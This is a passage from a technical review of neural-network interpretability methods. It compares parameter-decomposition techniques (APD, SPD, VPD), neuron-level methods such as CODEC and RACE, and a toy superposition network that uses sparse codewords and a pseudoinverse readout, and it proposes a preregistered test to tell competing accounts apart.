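If VPD recovers mechanisms that exist in the network, it should find much the same subcomponents when started from different random values. For two decompositions of the four-layer model, the average best-match cosine similarity was 0.48 for the writing directions and 0.51 for the reading directions. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04, so the runs agree far more than chance, but directions with a similarity of 0.5 are still 60 degrees apart. An average like this could mean that some subcomponents match almost perfectly and others not at all, or that all of them match moderately.

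Vigouroux and Sharkey list several reasons for disagreement, some of them harmless. Two runs can divide a mechanism of higher rank differently and both be right, as with the 50 pieces of W_out. Other disagreements come from real errors. A run may not have fully converged, or the query and key matrices may have shifted in tandem, so that they still work with each other but use slightly different directions from those in the original model.

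The targeted decomposition of the numpy and pandas prompts agreed better between runs, especially in its reading directions. It also passed a second check, in which 69 of the joint decomposition's 77 subcomponents closely matched subcomponents found by decomposing each prompt separately. Of these, 18 had a match only for numpy, 19 only for pandas and 32 for both. But a narrow target can hide distinctions. The full VPD decomposition uses at least 1,708 subcomponents on the same two prompts. Much of the difference arises because the targeted method can merge parts that always act together on the chosen inputs, and with only two inputs, many parts do.

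Comparing how well each output matrix's pieces and their sum match between seeds could also help decide between the two accounts. If the matrix is one block, the pieces should match poorly while the sum matches well. If it divides into separate mechanisms, the pieces should match well too. However, Vigouroux and Sharkey suspect that drift also affects the reading directions of MLP output matrices, which would lower the match between pieces on either account.

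### Circuits that leave something out

A decomposition can reproduce the right answer and still leave out much of what the model does to reach it. Bushnaq and colleagues show this with the sentence "The princess lost her crown". They searched for the fewest subcomponents that could produce "her" after "lost" with everything else switched off, and found six. Four carry forward the information from the previous word that the princess is female, and the other two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. With only these six active, the probability of "her" is 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the full model.

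The explanation based on six subcomponents is badly incomplete. When an adversary can partly restore the other subcomponents, the probability of the right word falls below 0.0005. The six promote that word, but they don't suppress competing predictions from the rest of the model. A search that included the adversary kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability under the adversary was then 0.443.

In another of the group's examples, the model predicts a closing ">" after the text "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant attention output subcomponents of the second layer from the full model reduces this to 0.015. But in the simpler test, where the researchers switch off everything outside the circuit before removing the same subcomponents, the probability stays near 1. Anyone who used only that test would wrongly conclude that the second layer's attention plays no part in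 the prediction.

Even with adversarial masks, a method can miss a redundant mechanism, one that does the same job as another. Suppose two mechanisms each add 10 to the score of the right answer, and 15 wrong answers each have a score of zero. A softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, gives the right answer a probability of 0.9993 with one mechanism and almost exactly 1 with both. A method that uses as few parts as possible will therefore keep one mechanism and leave out the other. Adversarial masks don't reveal the omission, because removing any amount of the second mechanism barely changes the probabilities while the first stays in place.

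Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy model to check whether this happens in practice. Its input is a number from 1 to 15 followed by an equals sign, and its task is to copy the number. The model has two attention layers. During training, they dropped each layer's contribution 40 per cent of the time, but never both at once, so each layer had to learn to do the whole task alone. The attention layers feed into one more matrix, which the signal cannot bypass, as an example of a mechanism with no substitute.

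The test removes a subcomponent from both the full model and the reduced circuit, then compares the effects. If the circuit is missing a hidden substitute for that subcomponent, the removal should noticeably degrade the circuit's output but hardly change the full model's, where the substitute can take over. The decomposition of the copying model failed this test for many attention subcomponents, which means it had kept one copy of a mechanism and left the other in the unexplained remainder.

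Vigouroux and Sharkey ran the same test on two decompositions of language models. The one for numpy and pandas seemed complete. The other covered everything one model does with CSS, the language that styles web pages, and it showed preliminary signs of missing mechanisms. The test can only judge subcomponents whose removal barely affects the full model but measurably affects the circuit, so it may overlook other cases. Vigouroux and Sharkey add that nobody has yet dealt with the problem for full decompositions like VPD's.

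The figure of 205 subcomponents per token therefore estimates how many the model needs, and more may take part. A subcomponent can be unnecessary on a token because it has no effect there or because another has the same effect, so a low count for the output matrices is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than it looks. Redundancy also matters to anyone trying to remove knowledge from a model, since deleting one copy of a fact leaves the other in place.

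### Methods that start from neurons

Researchers have also kept the neuron as the basic unit in large networks and looked for better ways to measure or group neurons. Their methods don't split the weights into mechanisms, so they don't need to identify which parts of the network could be removed in any combination.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea behind the toy network's neuron contributions to deep networks, where a neuron's effect on the output also depends on every layer after it. Its method, CODEC, estimates each neuron's contribution to the score of the network's top-ranked class, using gradients taken at several steps along a path from a baseline to the actual input. CODEC then uses a sparse autoencoder to look for groups of neurons, called modes, whose contributions tend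 to occur together.

The CODEC study applied its method to ResNet-50, a residual network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, using 50,000 images. It measured the contributions of channels, which are sets of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. At every layer examined, fewer channels contributed to a decision than were active. A highly active channel can also count against the answer, which its activity alone would not show. Modes based on contributions matched image classes better than modes based on activity, and were better guides to intervention. For the class "black widow", removing the 2 per cent of channels that mattered most in the two best-matching modes greatly reduced the network's accuracy on that class and left its accuracy on other classes largely unchanged.

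This is good evidence that the modes identify channels that matter for a class. It doesn't establish that the modes are the network's own units, because an autoencoder with a different size or penalty could group the same contributions differently. Melander and colleagues found that the reconstruction was stable over a range of settings, but many different sets of modes might reconstruct the contributions equally well.

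In language models with billions of parameters, computing gradients for every neuron takes a lot of computing power. *RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids gradients by splitting what an MLP adds to the residual stream into a sum with one term per neuron, the neuron's activity times its column of the output matrix. Each term is scored by how far it points in the direction of the total. If one neuron writes (3, 1) and another writes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0), so the neurons score 3 and 1. The second coordinates cancel and don't affect the scores. The method treats attention outputs the same way.

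RACE collects these scores over many examples from one domain, such as programming or mathematics, and ranks neurons by a cautious estimate of their average score. A neuron with a few very high scores therefore ranks below one that contributes steadily. Wang and colleagues can also exclude neurons that rank highly on a reference domain, to separate neurons for programming from those the model uses for everything. In models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, they report that suppressing the selected neurons did more domain-specific damage than suppressing neurons chosen with gradient-based methods, and that scoring took about a hundredth of the computation.

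RACE splits each output matrix by neuron, so the pieces add up exactly on every input, with no remainder to handle. However, if a neuron has several roles, its piece combines them all. A neuron may also score near zero because other neurons cancel its output, even though the cancellation is important. Turner and his co-authors found this with position signals in their one-layer transformer.

A third group of studies examines whether the neuron is the right unit. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) test whether two functions use separate parts of a network's activity under three definitions of "part". The strictest requires separate sets of neurons, the next allows a rotation of the activity before splitting it, and the loosest allows a reversible linear change of basis, within limits. They train the change of basis so that each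 part contains enough information for its own function. They then remove one part at a time and count the functions as separate if each removal harms only that part's function.

The methods give their clearest result in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. The networks had learned 11 tasks modelled on laboratory experiments, such as responding in the direction opposite to a signal or saying which of two signals was stronger. In networks with the smooth tanh nonlinearity, splitting by neurons gave a separation score of 0.00, and searching for a better assignment of neurons raised it only to 0.08. A rotation raised it to 0.37 and a general linear change to 0.47. In networks with softplus, a smooth relative of the ReLU, the neurons were already specialised, and splitting by them scored 0.59. A rotation raised this to 0.73 and the more flexible linear change to 0.70,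 so extra flexibility does not always raise the score.

Using VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues also found that the second layer's attention to recent tokens is spread over several attention heads, the units into which designers divide attention. A single query subcomponent spans these heads, and removing it sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them. Removing any other query subcomponent made no noticeable difference. Analysing each head separately would have revealed several partial versions of the same behaviour.

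Saha and colleagues report the same pattern in pretrained vision and language models, where content separates from style and grammar separates from meaning. The evidence for these models is less direct, because they check only whether inputs that are close together in one part share the property attributed to that part. This shows that the information is separable, but not that the network uses it separately.

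A change of basis can give each of two functions its own part of a network, but it cannot do the same for all 100 mappings in the toy network, because the network's 50 neurons have at most 50 independent directions of activity.

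## A test network whose mechanism is known

Nobody has been able to check either reading of W_out against a known answer. Such a check would need a network whose mechanism researchers have worked out by other means, such as reading its weights directly and rebuilding it from a short description. The original toy network is unsuitable because its low loss came from the mixing matrix. Agreement between APD, SPD and VPD could not replace this check, because the methods share assumptions and several authors.

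Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim published a replacement network in July 2026. They belong to the same small circle of researchers, and Bushnaq suggested changing the loss, but the analysis of the network does not use parameter decomposition.

### Why the fourth power favours sharing

The new network again has 100 inputs and 50 ReLU neurons without biases. Each input is active with probability 0.02, so two are active on average. The network has no residual connection, so the mixing matrix is zero and output i only has to equal ReLU(x_i). The simplest version also has no embedding, so W_in and W_out have 5,000 weights each.

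With these changes alone, the network still learns 50 dedicated neurons. To get it to share neurons, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the squared error with the fourth power of the error (L⁴ loss), which penalizes one large error much more than several small ones.

The fourth-power error is lower when a neuron serves two mappings than when it is dedicated to one, whereas the squared error is x²/2 in both cases. With output weights of one half, an input of x to the shared neuron causes two errors of x/2, whose fourth powers add up to x⁴/8. A dedicated neuron makes no error on its own mapping and an error of x on the other, so its fourth-power error averages x⁴/2 across the two.

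A similar calculation works for the whole layer. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give the general form of the limit behind the earlier estimate of the original network's interference. If F features share d neurons and each comes out at full strength, the average squared cross-talk is at least

(F − d) / (d(F − 1))

which is 1/99 for 100 features and 50 neurons. Now suppose that one input is 1 and its output is a. The squared errors at the other 99 outputs then add up to at least a², so the total squared error is at least (1 − a)² + a². This is never below one half, which is what dedicated neurons achieve on average. With fourth powers and the cross-talk spread evenly, the total is

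(1 − a)⁴ + a⁴/99

which is smallest when a is about 0.82. The total is then about 0.006, while dedicated neurons still average one half.

In the trained network, a is about 0.81. The close match may be partly luck, because the calculation assumes a single active input and perfectly even cross-talk. It still supports Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's explanation that the network keeps its outputs below their targets to limit interference. Squared error does not lead to this solution because, when a is 0.81, the total squared error is at least 0.69, which is higher than with dedicated neurons.

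The measured advantage is smaller than the ideal one but still large. A network that ignores half of the mappings has about 28 times the L⁴ loss of the trained network, or 26 times if it outputs a constant for the ignored half.

Shi and colleagues warn that a lower loss does not by itself prove computation in superposition. The distribution of errors across mappings is better evidence. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured each mapping's squared error on positive inputs, then divided the standard deviation across mappings by the mean. Squared-error training gave a ratio of 0.999, because half of the mappings had almost no error and half had a lot. Training with exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 gave ratios between 0.028 and 0.046, which hardly varied over ten seeds, so the low ratio is not specific to an exponent of 4.

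### Codewords and a pseudoinverse

The weights in W_in fall into two groups. Most are around −0.02, and the rest are around 0.34. For each input, the neurons with large weights form what Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call its codeword. A codeword contains 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. When one input is positive, the neurons in its codeword become active, and the ReLU sets all the others to zero.

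W_out then has to recover 100 outputs from 50 neurons. W_in has no exact inverse, because many different sets of inputs produce the same neuron activity. A pseudoinverse gives the one with the smallest sum of squares.

In the invented network with three inputs and two neurons, setting input 1 to 1 gives the activities (1, 0.5). The pseudoinverse returns the inputs (0.76, −0.24, 0.35) because they would give the same activities and have a smaller sum of squares. The first is correctly the largest, but the other two are interference.

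In the 50-neuron network, the trained W_out has a cosine similarity of 0.996 with a scaled-up pseudoinverse of W_in. The scaling compensates for the fact that a plain pseudoinverse would return only about half of each input. Borobia and colleagues prove that, for any fixed code, the linear readout that minimizes squared cross-talk is the pseudoinverse with each output rescaled to full strength, which makes it less surprising that training produces something similar.

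### Rebuilding the network

In one check, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim placed the activity that one input produced on the neurons of a second input's codeword, using every pair of codewords of equal length. The largest output was always the one that belonged to the second codeword. This shows that an input's identity depends more on which neurons are active than on their exact activities. The test is not very demanding, though, because the large weights are fairly similar to begin with.

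Rebuilding the network is more demanding. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept only the list of codewords and three numbers: one weight for neurons in a codeword, one for all other neurons, and the scale of the pseudoinverse. They also replaced the trained codewords with artificial ones.

| Input matrix | Output matrix | L⁴ loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | 1.00 |
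| Trained | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.15 |
| Trained codewords, two weights | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| Trained codewords, individually fitted weights | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
| Trained codewords, two weights | Trained separately | 1.06 |
| Random codewords of 5 neurons | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.90 |
| Designed codewords of 5 neurons | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.12 |

The designed codewords share the neurons evenly and overlap as little as possible. To reduce the overlap, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeatedly swapped neurons between codewords and kept each swap that did not increase it. The resulting network performs about as well as the one rebuilt from the trained codewords, so the particular codewords that training found do not seem to be special.

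Borobia and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from 400 small networks they trained. Codes trained under L⁴ loss came within 0.02 per cent of the minimum possible cross-talk, while those trained under squared error had 18 to 32 times that minimum. But random codes also come very close to the minimum, so low cross-talk does not show that training found an especially clever arrangement.

The remaining gap of 12 or 13 per cent comes from details that nobody fully understands. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the large weights. But the best-fitting weights vary almost as much in a designed code that uses every neuron equally. W_out also differs slightly from a pseudoinverse. This difference matters little if training can adjust W_in to match it, since a network trained with an exact scaled pseudoinverse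 throughout training has only 1.05 times the loss.

This explains the trained network well, but not completely. The designed network may be more useful for testing decompositions, because it performs almost as well and its weights contain only the codewords and three chosen numbers.

### Sparse codes in other networks

Theorists proposed codes of this kind before anyone observed them in a trained network. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed a one-layer network that computes the AND of every pair of its inputs, using random sparse codes to share the neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say their own network appears to be an instance of this idea, but they call the match suggestive because the theory concerns true-or-false inputs, while their network computes continuous ReLUs.

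Training does not always lead to sparse codes, even on the task the theory was built for. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* describes a network that was trained to compute the AND of every pair of inputs and learned a dense solution, in which every neuron helps compute every output.

A more similar network appears in Gibson's *Neural networks learn bloom filters* (2026). It receives a weighted sum of a few tokens from a large vocabulary and has to give those tokens equal probability, whatever their weights. Gibson found that each token has its own sparse set of positions, much like a codeword. The layer computes the union of the input tokens' positions, and the output favours every token whose positions are all in that union.

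The network works like a Bloom filter, a compact way of storing a set, and produces the same kind of error. If the input tokens together occupy all of another token's positions, the network gives that token a high probability too. In Gibson's network, the large output and input weights occupy exactly the same positions.

Gibson cannot yet explain why the probabilities are so nearly equal. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that the unexplained parts of the two networks are almost the same, including the uneven weights within codewords. Gibson's network also keeps its residual connection, which makes it a useful second case for this dispute.

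### What each account predicts

Supporters of both accounts can cite the new network's W_out as evidence. Those who favor the whole-layer account can argue that W_out performs a single operation, inverting W_in. Changing one codeword can change every row of a pseudoinverse, so no row is strictly independent of the others. Once W_in is known, a single number, the scale, describes nearly all of W_out.

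Supporters of the per-mapping account can point out that the codewords overlap only a little, which makes the pseudoinverse similar to a scaled transpose of W_in. The network therefore computes each output mainly from the neurons in that output's codeword. Bushnaq's comments in the discussion of the SPD paper give the per-mapping account some theoretical support. He said that circuits computed in superposition inevitably interfere, but that each still has its own vector in weight space. In this network, the vector for mapping 42 could combine column 42 of W_in with row 42 of W_out.

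The codewords also allow a third answer, which neither account proposes. When one input is positive, only 5 to 7 neurons are active. The columns of W_out for the other 43 to 45 neurons multiply zeros, so researchers could remove them without changing any output, including the interference. Splitting W_out by neuron therefore gives 50 pieces, of which this input needs only 5 to 7. (A negative input weakly activates most of the neurons outside its codeword, but with weights of only about 0.02.)

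The counting argument that limited exact splits of the original W_out does not apply here, because it requires any 50 activity patterns to be independent. For any given neuron in the new network, about 89 of the 100 patterns leave that neuron at zero, so those patterns span at most 49 dimensions.

The strict form of the whole-layer account is wrong about this network, because a single positive input does not use all of W_out. This does not make the per-mapping account right, however, because keeping only row 42 preserves output 42 but removes the interference in the other outputs. Keeping the columns for the active neurons preserves all the outputs. If the output has to stay the same, the best way to divide W_out appears to be into each neuron's output weights, even though each neuron serves 10 to 12 mappings.

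These are predictions from the weights. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a run of APD, SPD or VPD on this network. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say they will use the network to test such methods. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, which also appeared in July, used the original toy network.

### How far the network can stand in for others

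The missing residual connection is a smaller problem than it seems, because researchers could restore it without bringing back the mixing matrix. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also trained a version with the original random embedding in 1,000 dimensions, and its codewords and loss were practically the same. They then replaced the unembedding with an exact pseudoinverse of the embedding, which removes the cross-talk between inputs, and the loss stayed within 1 per cent. If the residual connection were restored with that unembedding, the direct path would contribute exactly x_i, and the layer would still have to compute exactly ReLU(x_i).

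Having only one layer is a more serious limit, because Bushnaq's argument for an undivided output matrix concerns errors that later neurons can filter out, and this network has no later neurons. The network's task is also very simple, since all 100 functions are the same and none depends on another.

The network also uses an unusual loss, L⁴, which Linda and Phil found penalises positive and negative interference equally. Language models usually train with cross-entropy, which rewards a high probability for the correct token and arguably produced the clearest superposition in their small experiments. A result on the L⁴ network could therefore show that a decomposition method makes mistakes, but not how the output matrices of language models usually divide.

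### A test that could separate the accounts

A fair test would use several trained networks and several designed ones, all with the 1,000-dimensional embedding. It would also need two controls. The decomposition method should split W_out by mapping in a network trained with squared error, because that network has dedicated neurons. It should also leave the inserted identity matrix whole in the small superposition model. A method that fails either control cannot settle the question.

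The researchers should publish their predictions before running anything. Borobia and colleagues did this for one measurement. They registered a prediction of 10.79 for their widest networks and later measured 10.51. For W_out, the three possible answers lead to clearly different results when one piece is subtracted from the trained matrix and the network is run on each input in turn.

| How W_out divides | Pieces needed for one positive input | Effect of subtracting one piece |
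|---|---|---|
| By mapping | 1 of 100, if interference may go | One output falls to about zero, and the other 99 stay the same |
| By neuron | 5 to 7 of 50 | 10 to 12 mappings each lose roughly a sixth of their output |
| Not at all | All 50 | Most mappings change |

The test has to subtract components that the method found from the original weights, with the rest of the network intact. This is possible because any combination of components is a valid set of weights for the original network, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out in the VPD paper. Subtracting rows that the researchers chose themselves would prove nothing, since any matrix can be split into rows.

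Settings need the same care, because they influenced the earlier results. For SPD and VPD, the importance penalty should range over several powers of ten, and VPD should run with and without its penalty on frequently used subcomponents. APD's k should range from about 1 to 4, and its penalty on singular values should also vary. By the same count as for the original network, an undivided W_out would need up to 2.87 components per sample, so a lower k could rule out an undivided W_out in advance.

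For every setting, the researchers should report two errors, one at the outputs whose inputs are active and one at the rest. They could then discard any setting that changes the active outputs by more than, say, 5 per cent, and plot the number of pieces against the interference lost. The 5 per cent limit is arbitrary, but fixing it beforehand prevents anyone from choosing it to suit the result.

Each decomposition should also run from several seeds, since only separate mechanisms should give the same pieces every time. *Targeted Recovery* offers a useful baseline by also matching a finished decomposition against an untrained one, which shows how much similarity arises by chance.

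If the methods work as intended, they should divide W_out by neuron when the penalty is weak and the interference must be preserved, and by mapping when the penalty is stronger and some interference can be lost. If SPD needs all 50 pieces on every input at every acceptable setting, it is merging parts that the network can use separately. If APD divides W_out by mapping even when losing the interference is heavily penalised, it is imposing a division that the weights do not support.
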